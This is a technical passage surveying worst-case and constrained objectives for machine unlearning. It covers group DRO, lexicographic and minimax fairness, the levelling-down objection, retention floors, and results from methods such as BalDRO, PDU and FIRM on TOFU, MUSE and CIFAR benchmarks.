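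Minimizing the highest regret instead of the highest loss addresses uneven noise more directly. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) reports that a regret-based method outperformed group DRO on CelebA when added noise made some groups' labels less reliable than others', but did slightly worse without that noise. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) similarly uses excess loss because its groups have records of different tests, and a group with more tests can reach a lower loss.

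### A group that cannot improve

Suppose the model can't forget enough without damage of at least 0.5 to one of three equally large groups, perhaps because that group overlaps heavily with the forget set. The retention term $\alpha\max_g\Delta_g$ is then $0.5\alpha$ whether the damage to the three groups is (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) or (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), although any developer would prefer the first outcome.

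In unlearning, the objective may even favour the second outcome. Damage to the other two groups adds nothing to the retention term as long as it stays below 0.5, so any update that increases the damage within this limit while lowering the forget loss counts as an improvement. The group weights in the online algorithm make this worse, because the group that cannot improve keeps gaining weight until the others have almost none.

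Measuring excess loss over the original model does not solve this, because it still counts the unavoidable damage. The ideal baseline would be each group's lowest achievable loss in a model that has forgotten enough. If forgetting unavoidably harms only the first group, subtracting that baseline would leave (0, 0.1, 0.1) in the first outcome and (0, 0.5, 0.5) in the second. Estimating the baseline would require an unlearning run for each group.

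A tie-breaking rule avoids the extra runs. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, first minimize the highest group error. Among all models that achieve this minimum, they minimize the second-highest error, then the third-highest, and so on. This lexicographic rule selects (0.5, 0.1, 0.1). The philosopher John Rawls favoured the same tie-break for comparing societies, as Harsanyi (1975) notes in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*

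The rule is unstable when applied approximately. Diana and colleagues consider two models with group errors of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.52, 0, 0.5), and allow random mixtures of them. The exact rule selects the first model, whose third-highest error is 0. But if the lowest possible maximum is overestimated by just 0.01, an equal mixture also qualifies, with errors of (0.51, 0.25, 0.25). The rule then selects the mixture because its second-highest error is lower, and the third-highest error rises from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues give a more stable definition that limits the sum of the highest errors instead of each one separately. Their algorithms are provably efficient for convex problems, but this guarantee doesn't cover neural networks.

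A simpler approach is to cap the damage to each group and minimize the average damage within that limit. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) does this for group errors, and the retention floor applies the same idea to damage. With a cap of 0.5, reducing damage in the other two groups still improves the average. By varying the cap, a developer can also see how much the last bit of protection worsens the average. On COMPAS, the overall error was 44% when no false positives were allowed in any group and 39% when each group was allowed a false positive rate of up to 5%.

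### Levelling down

Two groups can become more equal because the better-off group becomes worse off, which philosophers call levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that this is common in methods meant to make classifiers fair.

A system that predicts lung cancer might miss more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A developer can make it flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. Beyond some point, the harm from added false alarms outweighs the benefit of catching more cancers. The developer can still close the remaining gap by flagging fewer white patients, but the system then misses more of their cancers and no Black patient benefits.

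This happens because many fairness measures require only that two numbers be equal, not that they be high. Developers then look for the most accurate model that satisfies the measure. Changing the predictions the model is least confident about reduces accuracy the least. Both groups have such predictions, and changing them in opposite directions closes the gap with little loss. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, and found that performance fell for the better-off group in both.

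Minimax fairness, which minimizes the highest group error, has a good defence against this objection. Compare its solution $\theta_{\text{mm}}$ with any model $\theta_{\text{eq}}$ that has the same error on every group. For each group $g$,

$$L_g(\theta_{\text{mm}}) \;\le\; \max_h L_h(\theta_{\text{mm}}) \;\le\; \max_h L_h(\theta_{\text{eq}}) \;=\; L_g(\theta_{\text{eq}}).$$

No group has a higher error under minimax training than when errors are equalized across groups. On the COMPAS training data, Diana and colleagues found that minimax training kept every group's error at or below about 32.5%, while equalizing errors raised every group's error to between 38% and 39%. When they predicted bicycle rentals with the seasons as groups, equalizing errors made predictions worse for autumn and winter without improving them for spring or summer.

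This defence applies only to the comparison with equal errors. A minimax model can still be worse for most groups than one trained on the average. Levelling down the better-off groups doesn't improve the minimax objective, but the objective doesn't penalise it either, and in unlearning the forgetting objective favours it whenever damaging those groups helps the model forget. Reports should therefore give the damage to every group, since a smaller gap between groups could mean that the worst group improved or that the others declined.

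### Maximin, average and priority

Even a worst-case objective that avoids these problems might protect the wrong ability. Suppose unlearning damages a model's ability to write Latin limericks by 0.9 and its ability to give first-aid advice by 0.3. Group DRO would prioritize the limericks because the damage there is larger. Whether that is right depends on how to weigh losses to different users, which philosophers have debated for decades.

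The following invented figures compare the damage to three equally large groups across three models that forget equally well. The priority-weighted score is the log-sum-exp at a temperature of 0.2. Lower is better in every column.

| Damage to the three groups | Average | Highest | Priority-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | **0.23** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.33 | **0.50** | 0.37 |
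| 0.52, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 | **0.35** |

Harsanyi gives the best-known case for the average. Someone who did not know which member of society they would be, and had an equal chance of being any of them, would choose the arrangement with the highest expected benefit. The maximin rule, which makes the worst outcome as good as possible, can lead to absurd choices. Someone in New York who followed it would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the flight might crash. In another example, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Under maximin, a doctor would treat the patient who also has terminal cancer and would gain a few months, instead of the patient who would recover fully. A worst-case objective has the same problem when the damage to the worst-off group can hardly be reduced.

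Rawls defended maximin by arguing that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means, and that sacrificing the worst-off person because others would gain more violates this principle. Harsanyi replied that denying someone a resource is different from using them as a means. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement reflects different moral ideals, not just a technical dispute about decision theory. For retain sets, maximin also has a practical justification, since developers may have no reliable figures for how much users need each ability.

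Priority weighting is a compromise between worst-case and average objectives. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, describes the view that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. On this view, levelling down, which makes some people worse off and benefits no one, is never an improvement. Parfit used levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, although *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist this objection.

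The weakness of giving priority to the worse off is that someone has to decide how strong the priority should be. Parfit discusses an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a parent can move to a city or a suburb. The city would give a healthy child a well-being of 20 and a disabled child 10, and the suburb would give them 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher average, but maximin selects the city because its minimum is 10 rather than 9. Maximizing the sum of the logarithms gives the disabled child some priority but still selects the suburb. Minimizing the sum of the reciprocals gives the disabled child more priority and narrowly selects the city.

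Setting the temperature involves the same choice, and a developer should be willing to defend the relative weights it implies. At a temperature of 0.2, a small reduction in damage counts $e^{(0.5-0.1)/0.2} \approx 7.4$ times as much in a group with damage of 0.5 as in an equally large group with damage of 0.1.

None of these arguments applies exactly, because abilities have no interests. The people who use the most damaged ability may rarely need it and may have lost little else. Damage also measures the drop in an ability, not its current level, so it does not identify the users whom the model serves worst.

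### How well the remedies work

Four adjustments to the maximum could address these problems: a moderate CVaR level, a soft maximum, a mixture with the mean, and importance weights. The next table shows the first three applied to the group that cannot improve. Its last column gives the weight on each of the two less damaged groups when damage is (0.5, 0.1, 0.1).

| Objective | Value at (0.5, 0.1, 0.1) | Value at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | Weight on each less damaged group |
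|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
| CVaR, worst two thirds | 0.30 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Log-sum-exp, temperature 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 11% |
| Half mean, half maximum | 0.37 | 0.50 | 17% |

All three distinguish the two outcomes, but CVaR does so only because its level is larger than the share of the group that cannot improve. At a level of one third, it would equal the maximum. A small damaged group gets most of the weight only if the level is low, but that weight does not help if the group cannot improve or consists of errors. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments on CelebA, the filtered methods worked best at a level of 25%, although the smallest group made up only about 0.8% of the data.

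A soft maximum over named groups handles this better, because its weights depend on how large the damage is, not only on which group is worst. At a temperature of 0.05, though, each less damaged group in the table would get only 0.03% of the weight, and the original problem would return. Softening the maximum also does not remove outliers. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) proposes a smooth form of DRO but still adds a filter for the worst-fitting observations.

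Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, soften the maximum by rank instead. To choose between models, they sort the groups from worst to best and divide the loss of the group in position $i$ by $\log_2(i+1)$. The three worst groups get weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, before any rescaling. Because the weights depend only on rank, an extreme loss cannot take all the weight, but a group gets the same extra weight over the next one whether its loss is slightly higher or far higher.

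Mixing the maximum with the mean guarantees some weight for every group. If the maximum makes up a share $\lambda$ of the objective, a group with share $p_g$ of the retain set has a weight of at least $(1-\lambda)p_g$. This keeps large groups from deteriorating unnoticed, but it does little for the second-worst group if that group is small. With an equal mixture, a group that makes up 1% of the retain set has a weight of only 0.5% whenever another group is worse.

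Only importance weights address the limerick problem. The developer multiplies each group's damage by a number $c_g$ that reflects how much the ability matters, and minimizes $\max_g c_g\Delta_g$. With weights of 0.1 for limericks and 1 for first aid, the scores become 0.09 and 0.3, so training prioritizes limiting the damage to first aid. The weights should reflect the stakes as well as how often people use an ability, since someone may need first-aid advice only once.

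With a soft maximum, the effect of these weights depends on where the developer applies them. Cutting a group's share $p_g$ to a tenth has the same effect on its term as reducing its damage by $\tau\log 10$, which is 0.46 at a temperature of 0.2 but only 0.12 at 0.05. At the lower temperature, limericks would still have far more weight than first aid. Multiplying the damage itself by $c_g$ avoids this.

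## Robust objectives tried inside unlearning

Researchers have used worst-case objectives in unlearning, but mostly on the forget set, where the adversary looks for examples that the model has not yet forgotten. A worst-case retention objective would instead target the retained abilities that suffer most. Two other objectives are described in similar terms and can be confused with it. In *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026), the adversary changes the model's parameters, rather than the data, to raise the forget loss. *Fast Machine Unlearning via Robust Training* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) minimizes loss on a worst-case retain set, but does so while training the original model, so that later removals start from a better position.

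### The hardest examples to forget

A model loses some facts much sooner than others during unlearning. If training continues until the most stubborn ones are gone, it keeps pushing on facts the model has already forgotten, which can damage its other abilities. To even out the pace, Shao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *BalDRO*, let an adversary reweight the forget set $D_f$ within a KL ball of radius $\eta$:

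$$\min_\theta\;\; \sup_{\text{KL}(Q\Vert D_f)\le\eta}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\bigl[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\bigr] \;+\; \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{x\in D_r}\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta).$$

The retain term is still an ordinary average. One variant, BalDRO-G, trains only on the half of each batch with the highest forget loss. Shao and colleagues describe this as an approximation to group DRO, but it uses no predefined groups, so it amounts to CVaR over the worst 50% of each batch. The other variant, BalDRO-DV, uses the log-sum-exp with a fixed temperature. At a temperature of 2, which worked best on TOFU, an example whose forget loss is 4 higher than another's gets $e^{4/2} \approx 7.4$ times the weight.

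The table shows results for each variant added to three unlearning methods, with Llama-2-7B forgetting 1% of TOFU's authors. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no reference model, and SatImp weights each token by how confidently the model predicts it. The original model has a utility of 0.628.

| Base method | Forget quality: alone | with G | with DV | Model utility: alone | with G | with DV |
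|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.578 | 0.613 | 0.582 |
| SimNPO | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.564 | 0.565 | 0.592 |
| SatImp | 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.007 | 0.534 | 0.600 | 0.548 |

Forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the model's answers to the forget questions are distributed like a retrained model's, and the best score is 1. The forget set here has only 40 questions, so small differences can change the score a lot. The rise from 0.77 to 0.99 means the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions shrank from 6/40 to 4/40.

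Utility rose in all six cases, and BalDRO-G recovered about 70% of the utility NPO had lost. On MUSE, retained knowledge rose in 10 of 12 comparisons, usually by less than two points. The largest fall was on Books, where BalDRO-DV lowered SimNPO's score from 59.7 to 53.9. Forgetting on MUSE remained far from complete. On News, NPO's score on the facts it was meant to forget fell from 59.8 to 57.5 at best, compared with 32.8 for a retrained model.

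Forgetting more evenly can therefore reduce average collateral damage, but it does not specifically protect the most damaged retained group. It could even increase the damage to an adjacent group if the examples hardest to forget are also the most entangled with that group. *GUARD* (2025) takes the opposite approach, giving less weight to forget examples whose gradients conflict with retention.

### A separate stage for the adjacent group

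In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng and colleagues divide the retain set into an adjacent group, which is closely related to the forget set, and a remote group containing everything else. In their main experiment, a ResNet-18 sorts CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad categories of five classes each. The model has to stop recognising aquarium fish as fish. The other four fish classes form the adjacent group, and the remaining 95 classes form the remote group.

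The forgotten and adjacent images share a label, which makes this a hard test. DELETE, a method designed to remove whole classes, got every forgotten training image wrong and kept 98.4% accuracy on the remote group. But its accuracy on the adjacent group fell to 3.6%, probably because it had learned to avoid the label "fish" altogether. The adjacent group makes up 4 of the 99 retained classes, so average retained accuracy was still

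$$\frac{4}{99}(3.6\%) + \frac{95}{99}(98.4\%) \approx 94.5\%.$$

The method of Cheng and colleagues has two stages. The first raises the forget loss while holding the remote group's loss at its original value. Writing $\delta(\theta) = L_{\text{remote}}(\theta) - L_{\text{remote}}(\theta_{\text{orig}})$, it minimizes the augmented Lagrangian

$$-L(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\delta(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\delta(\theta)^2,$$

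where $L(\theta; D_f)$ is the ordinary loss on the forget set. After each step, the multiplier changes by $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \mu\,\delta(\theta)$. If the remote group's loss has risen, $\lambda$ grows and the next steps protect that group more strongly. The squared term adds an immediate penalty for any deviation.

This stage leaves out the adjacent group because its gradients conflict with forgetting. Afterwards, the model gets only 0.1% of the adjacent images right, similar to DELETE.

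The second stage restores the adjacent group. It follows the gradient $g_{\text{adj}}$ of that group's loss, after removing any part that would change the forget loss or the remote loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\bigl(g_{\text{adj}} - \text{Proj}_V\, g_{\text{adj}}\bigr),$$

where $V$ is the space spanned by the gradients of the other two losses. For a small enough step, the adjacent loss falls while the others stay almost constant, unless $g_{\text{adj}}$ lies entirely within $V$.

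As described earlier, a constant mean forget loss can hide the return of some forgotten images. Suppose two forgotten images both have a loss of 5, and an update changes these losses to 1 and 9. The mean is still 5, but the model may recognise the first image again. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a penalty that compares the sorted forget losses before and after:

$$W_2^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\bar a_i - \bar b_i\bigr)^2.$$

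Here $\bar a_i$ is the $i$-th smallest loss at the end of stage one, $\bar b_i$ is the $i$-th smallest loss now, and $N$ is the number of forget examples. In the example, the penalty is $(4^2 + 4^2)/2 = 16$.

| Accuracy (%) | Forgotten, training | Adjacent, training | Remote, training | Adjacent, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 |
| Retrained model | 38.4 | 100.0 | – | 83.9 |
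| DELETE | 0.0 | 3.6 | 98.4 | 2.8 |
| SalUn | 3.2 | 52.3 | 86.4 | 34.9 |
| Two-stage method | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 78.2 |
| Two-stage method without the penalty | 18.9 | – | – | 87.0 |

The two-stage method avoids nearly all the damage that DELETE does to the adjacent group. It also forgets more than retraining does, since a model retrained without aquarium fish still classifies 38% of them as fish. Removing the penalty raises accuracy on adjacent test images by 9 points, but the model then recognises almost a fifth of the forgotten training images again. There is therefore still some conflict between forgetting and preserving accuracy on the adjacent group.

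The developer names the adjacent group in advance, and no adversary looks for the worst group, so the method is not minimax training. Averaging within each group could still hide damage to a single class, whether one of the 95 remote classes or one of the four kinds of fish in the adjacent group.

A further experiment suggests that the second stage contributes less to protecting the adjacent group than the comparison with DELETE implies. When stage one constrained the average loss over the whole retain set, including the adjacent group, accuracy was 98.3% on adjacent training images and 72.8% on adjacent test images. The model still recognised 7.1% of the forgotten training images. (These figures follow the labels in the paper's text. Its table swaps the labels of the two versions, which does not fit the other results.) The second stage therefore improved forgetting and generalization, but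 a single average constraint was enough to protect the adjacent training images.

This probably worked because the original classifier fitted its training set perfectly, and keeping the mean loss near zero also keeps the loss low for every sizeable group. A language model's loss stays well above zero, so a decrease in one group's loss can offset a large increase in another's in the mean.

Results on other tasks varied. When a vision transformer had to forget dogs but keep other mammals, accuracy on training images of the other mammals was 99.0% with the two-stage method and 39.5% with DELETE. On CelebA, the two-stage method lowered accuracy on adjacent test images from 89.9% to 75.1%, and the model still recognised 25.5% of the forgotten ones. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, a simpler method called SCRUB, which alternates between raising the forget loss and training on the retain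 set, did about as well. Its accuracy was 100.0% on adjacent training images and 1.9% on forgotten ones.

None of these comparisons includes a method that simply gives the adjacent group a higher fixed weight, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the projection.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of putting images in the wrong group. Moving 20% of the remote images into the adjacent group did not reduce training accuracy on adjacent images, but moving 20% of the adjacent images into the remote group reduced it from 98.2% to 93.9%. This gives developers some reason to put an example in the adjacent group when they are unsure whether it belongs there.

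### Deletion requests from one group

Forgetting can also harm a group when most of the deleted examples come from it. De Min and colleagues note that people do not request deletion at equal rates, citing research in which wealthier and more educated people were more likely to ask. When the deleted CelebA photographs were mainly of blond men, accuracy on the remaining blond men fell after retraining, as described earlier, and after unlearning with the existing methods L1-sparse, SalUn and SCRUB.

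The remedy for retraining was to draw each group in its original proportion. De Min and colleagues combine this with an approximate method, MIU, which avoids retraining from scratch. MIU reduces the mutual information between the model's internal features $Z$ and the group $G$ on the forget set:

$$I(Z;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid Z).$$

$H(G)$ is the uncertainty about which group an example belongs to, and $H(G \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the features are known. If the features contain no information about the group, the mutual information is zero. Each group combines a label with a personal attribute, such as blond hair with male, so removing this information also removes information needed to predict the label. A second term keeps the model's mutual information close to the original model's to limit side effects on other groups.

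On CelebA, Waterbirds and FairFace (a collection of face photographs), MIU outperformed the three existing methods at both forgetting and preserving group accuracy. MIU has no worst-group objective, and its group weights come from how many examples the developer deleted, so they do not respond to damage during training. They would not help an adjacent group that lost no examples but shares features with the forget set.

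### Drawing neighbours more often

A developer can also set the weights by distance from the forget set. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, published in October 2026, use this idea in a reinforcement learning method called KARU. Adaptive neighbourhood sampling, one part of the method, ranks retained examples from nearest to farthest, using the original model's representations. It then draws each example $x$ with probability proportional to

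$$w(x) = 1 + b\cdot\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\lceil a\,|D_r|\rceil}\Bigr),$$

where $a$ is the fraction of the retain set that gets extra weight and $b$ is the strength of the boost. Suppose there are 1,000 retained examples, $a$ is 20% and $b$ is 4. The nearest example gets a weight of almost 5, the 100th gets 3, and everything from the 200th on gets 1. The nearest fifth of the retain set then supplies 43% of the draws.

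Xu and colleagues tested the sampling on RWKU with Llama-3-8B by adding it to a version of their method that already had every other component. RWKU's retention score measures how well the model answers questions about neighbouring facts, so it is a direct measure of performance on an adjacent group. The results below are for two reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Neighbour score, uniform → weighted | Forget score (lower is better), uniform → weighted |
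|---|---|---|
| PPO | 61.6 → 67.7 | 24.0 → 23.7 |
| GRPO | 65.3 → 71.1 | 22.1 → 22.6 |

This is the cleanest evidence so far that emphasizing neighbours protects them, because only the sampling changed and forgetting stayed about the same. The gain was about 6 points, but most of the drop from the original model's score of 87.6 remained.

The method minimizes a weighted average whose weights are fixed before training. This worked partly because the distances barely changed in the run that Xu and colleagues tracked, where the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.998. Fixed weights cannot increase if a distant group is badly damaged, and they stay high for near neighbours that are already safe.

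### Retention floors

A retention floor responds to measured damage. It limits each group's damage $\Delta_g$ to a tolerance $\varepsilon_g$. To train with floors, a developer gives each group a multiplier $\lambda_g$ and solves

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \sum_g \lambda_g\bigl(\Delta_g(\theta) - \varepsilon_g\bigr).$$

If a group exceeds its tolerance, the inner maximization can raise that group's multiplier without limit, which rules out the model however low its forget loss is. If a group is below its tolerance, the best multiplier is zero. The problem is therefore equivalent to minimizing the forget loss while keeping every group within its tolerance.

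In practice, training alternates between two updates, with $\nabla L_g$ as the gradient of group $g$'s loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\Bigl(\nabla L_{\text{forget}} + \sum_g \lambda_g \nabla L_g\Bigr), \qquad \lambda_g \leftarrow \max\bigl\{0,\; \lambda_g + \eta_\lambda(\Delta_g - \varepsilon_g)\bigr\}.$$

The multipliers act as group weights, much like $\alpha q_g$ in group DRO. The group DRO weights always add up to $\alpha$, but with floors the multipliers can all be zero, so training can focus on forgetting.

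The two objectives are closely related. Minimizing $L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\max_g\Delta_g$ is the same as choosing a common limit $t$ along with the model:

$$\min_{\theta,\,t}\;\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta_g(\theta) \le t \;\text{ for every } g.$$

Adding multipliers and setting the derivative with respect to $t$ to zero gives $\sum_g\lambda_g = \alpha$. In group DRO, the developer therefore sets the total weight on damage, $\alpha$, and training finds the limit. With floors, the developer sets the limits instead, and training finds the weights.

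In the four-group example, suppose every tolerance is 0.06, the multipliers start at zero and $\eta_\lambda$ is 1. Groups A and B, with damage of 0.02 and 0.03, keep multipliers of zero. If damage stayed fixed for 10 updates, group C's multiplier would reach 0.4 and group D's 8.4. If training then cut group D's damage from 0.90 to 0.03, its multiplier would fall by only 0.03 per update and take 280 updates to return to zero. Until then, training would keep giving extra weight to a group that already meets its floor.

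Fixed multipliers also have the same weakness as fixed group weights. In the earlier example, three models have losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). If all three forget equally well, minimizing the loss with fixed multipliers never selects the third, although only the third meets a limit of 0.6 on both groups. Adding a squared penalty, $\frac{\rho}{2}\max(0, \Delta_g - \varepsilon_g)^2$, solves this when $\rho$ is large enough, because it penalizes the first two models and adds nothing to the third.

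### One constraint on the average

Most published methods of this kind have only one retention constraint. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, introduced primal-dual unlearning (PDU), which requires

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le (1+a)\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{orig}}),$$

where $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the mean loss over the retain set and $a$ is the permitted relative increase. Training updates one multiplier by the rule above. Its forget loss flattens the model's scores for possible next tokens until none stands out.

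If the original mean loss is 1.2 and $a$ is 5%, the mean may rise by at most 0.06. The damaged model in the four-group example stays within that limit, so PDU's multiplier would fall towards zero and the retain set would stop influencing training, even though group D's damage is still 0.90. With separate floors, groups C and D would keep gaining weight.

On TOFU, when Llama-3.1-8B was trained to forget 10% of the authors, PDU raised model utility from 0.628 to 0.725 and had the best forgetting score of the methods tested. On MUSE News, however, it lowered Llama-2-7B's score on retained knowledge from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of the five unlearning methods tested. Limiting training loss therefore does not guarantee a similar limit on lost answers, even on average.

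*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) attributes some of PDU's problems to its multiplier, which rises and falls at the same rate and can make training oscillate. BLADE lowers the multiplier much more slowly than it raises it. It also takes several training steps on the retain set before each forgetting step, and stops applying the forgetting loss to a token once the model is uncertain enough about it. On MUSE Books, BLADE scored 0.638 on retained knowledge, compared with 0.372 for PDU. The two methods differ in several ways, so this gap does not measure the benefit of the new multiplier rule alone.

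Applying BLADE's rule to small groups could make groups with noisier measurements gain weight faster, whether or not they were more damaged. Suppose a group is exactly at its limit, but its measured damage varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rises and falls in its multiplier cancel out on average if their rates are equal, but if the multiplier falls at only a tenth of the rate at which it rises, it grows by about $0.036\rho$ per step, where $\rho$ is the step size. Measuring damage over more examples before each update would reduce this effect.

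*SAUL* (2026) instead treats retention as the objective and forgetting as the constraint. It minimizes the mean retain loss subject to a minimum forget loss, and applies forgetting pressure only when that minimum is not met. A developer could keep this constraint but minimize the worst group's damage instead of the mean. The developer would then not need to know in advance which retention floors are achievable.

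The closest published method to separate floors is for federated unlearning, in which several organisations keep their data private and send only model updates to a central server. Shah, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *FIRM*, give each organisation with retained data its own constraint and multiplier. The server never sees that data, so it estimates damage from Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the loss for each parameter. If $F_k(j)$ is this sensitivity for organisation $k$ and parameter $j$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the server changes a proposed update $u(j)$ to

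$$u^*(j) = \frac{u(j)}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(j)}.$$

With one organisation, a multiplier of 3 and a sensitivity of 1, the update to a parameter shrinks to a quarter of its original size. If the sensitivity is zero, the update does not change. An organisation whose constraint is already met has a multiplier of zero.

These constraints limit an estimate of damage, not the measured loss. The estimate covers only the most sensitive 10% of parameters and counts any change to them as damage, even one that improves the model. In the main experiments, only one organisation has retained data, and the main comparisons with other methods omit the constraints, so they do not test whether separate floors protect the worst group.

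### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare minimax and average retention in approximate unlearning, with everything else fixed, and report the damage to the worst retained group. The closest experiment is in BalDRO. Using NPO, Shao and colleagues compared applying DRO to both the forget and retain losses with applying it only to the forget loss and averaging the retain loss. Averaging the retain loss gave a better combination of utility and forgetting on both TOFU and MUSE. They concluded that the imbalance between examples is mainly in the forget set.

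The experiment does not support that conclusion for groups of abilities. The adversary reweighted individual examples, a design that also did badly in the language-model experiments of Oren and colleagues. Shao and colleagues measured retention only by overall scores. Worst-case training often gives up some average performance to protect a small group, so overall scores would reflect that loss but could miss the improvement for the small group.

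De Min and colleagues reported results by group, but these were for retraining rather than unlearning. Group DRO preserved the original group accuracies less well than sampling each group in its original proportion, and on FairFace it lowered test accuracy by 5.8 points. Their version of group DRO minimized raw loss, so the result does not show how group DRO on excess loss would perform.

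## When a neighbouring ability cannot be saved

Sometimes no model can both forget enough and meet the retention floor for an adjacent group. The developer then has to give up some of the forgetting or some of the neighbouring ability.

### Two constraints on one training step

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, work out when a small training step can raise the forget loss without raising the retain loss. Write $g_f$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the mean forget loss and the mean retain loss. If a step changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, the losses change by approximately $\langle g_f, \Delta\theta\rangle$ and $\langle g_r, \Delta\theta\rangle$. The step has to satisfy

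$$\langle g_r, \Delta\theta\rangle \le 0, \qquad \langle g_f, \Delta\theta\rangle \ge Q, \qquad \lVert\Delta\theta\rVert \le R.$$

The first constraint stops the retain loss from rising, and the second makes the forget loss rise by at least $Q$. The limit $R$ keeps the step short enough for the approximation to hold.

Chen and colleagues measure hardness by $\kappa = \langle g_r, g_f\rangle$, which is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions. Assume that a step of length $R$ can raise the forget loss by $Q$ at all. Then no step meets both constraints if and only if

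$$\kappa \;>\; \kappa_2 = \lVert g_r\rVert\sqrt{\lVert g_f\rVert^2 - \frac{Q^2}{R^2}}.$$

When $\kappa$ is positive and the angle between the gradients is $\varphi$, a suitable step exists exactly when

$$Q \le R\,\lVert g_f\rVert \sin\varphi.$$

An example with two gradients in the plane shows why. The step that forgets most without raising the retain loss is perpendicular to $g_r$, and the forget gradient's component in that direction is only $\sin\varphi$ times its length. In the table, both gradients have length 1, $R$ is 0.1 and $Q$ is 0.05, so the threshold $\kappa_2$ is 0.87.

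| Angle | Hardness $\kappa$ | Largest rise in forget loss with no rise in retain loss | Lowest possible change in retain loss if forget loss rises by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.100 | −0.087 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.087 | −0.050 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 20° | 0.94 | 0.034 | +0.017 |
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +0.050 |

The last column comes from the formula for the minimum cost,

$$\frac{\kappa Q}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2} - \lVert g_\perp\rVert\sqrt{R^2 - \frac{Q^2}{\lVert g_f\rVert^2}},$$

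where $g_\perp$ is the part of $g_r$ perpendicular to $g_f$. In this example, it holds for angles up to 120°. Beyond that, ordinary training on the retain set already forgets fast enough.

The threshold depends on how quickly the developer wants the model to forget. When the gradients are 20° apart, raising the forget loss by 0.05 per step damages the retain set, but raising it by 0.034 does not. The model can still forget at some rate without this damage unless the gradients are exactly parallel.

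The theorem also covers only one step from the current model. A longer sequence of steps might reduce performance on the retain set and restore it later, as the two-stage method of Cheng and colleagues did with the adjacent group. A failed test is therefore a reason to slow down or change methods before giving up on a group.

### Groups that the average gradient hides

Chen and colleagues use the average retain gradient, so a small adjacent group barely affects their test. Suppose the gradient for 97% of the retain set is at right angles to $g_f$, and the gradient for an adjacent group, the other 3%, is only 10° from $g_f$. All three gradients have length 1, and the two retain gradients lie on the same side of $g_f$. The average retain gradient is then about 88° from $g_f$, so the test lets forget loss rise by almost the full 0.1. That step would raise the adjacent group's loss by 0.098.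 A floor that allowed this group no damage would let forget loss rise by only 0.017.

The first step can also look safe because the forget and retain gradients point in opposite directions. This happens when the original model exactly minimizes the mean loss over all its training data and the retain set is everything outside the forget set, since the two gradients then sum to zero when weighted by set size. The average test therefore passes even if one group's gradient is nearly parallel to $g_f$.

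With a separate constraint for each group's gradient $g_i$, the largest possible rise in forget loss is

$$R\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\Bigl\lVert g_f - \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i\Bigr\rVert.$$

Adding a group can only lower this value. Two groups whose gradients lie 60° on either side of $g_f$ would each allow a rise of 0.087 alone, but together they allow none because their gradients add up to $g_f$. A developer therefore has to test floors together, since floors that are achievable separately may be impossible to meet at the same time.

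In experiments on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues made the forget set more like the retain set by replacing some images of one class with images from the whole dataset. Hardness rose with the share of images replaced (correlation about 0.99). At 75%, only their own algorithm made noticeable progress on either objective without harming the other. At 100%, even their algorithm could not avoid the conflict between the two. Hardness also rose during unlearning, so a step that is safe at the start may not be safe later.

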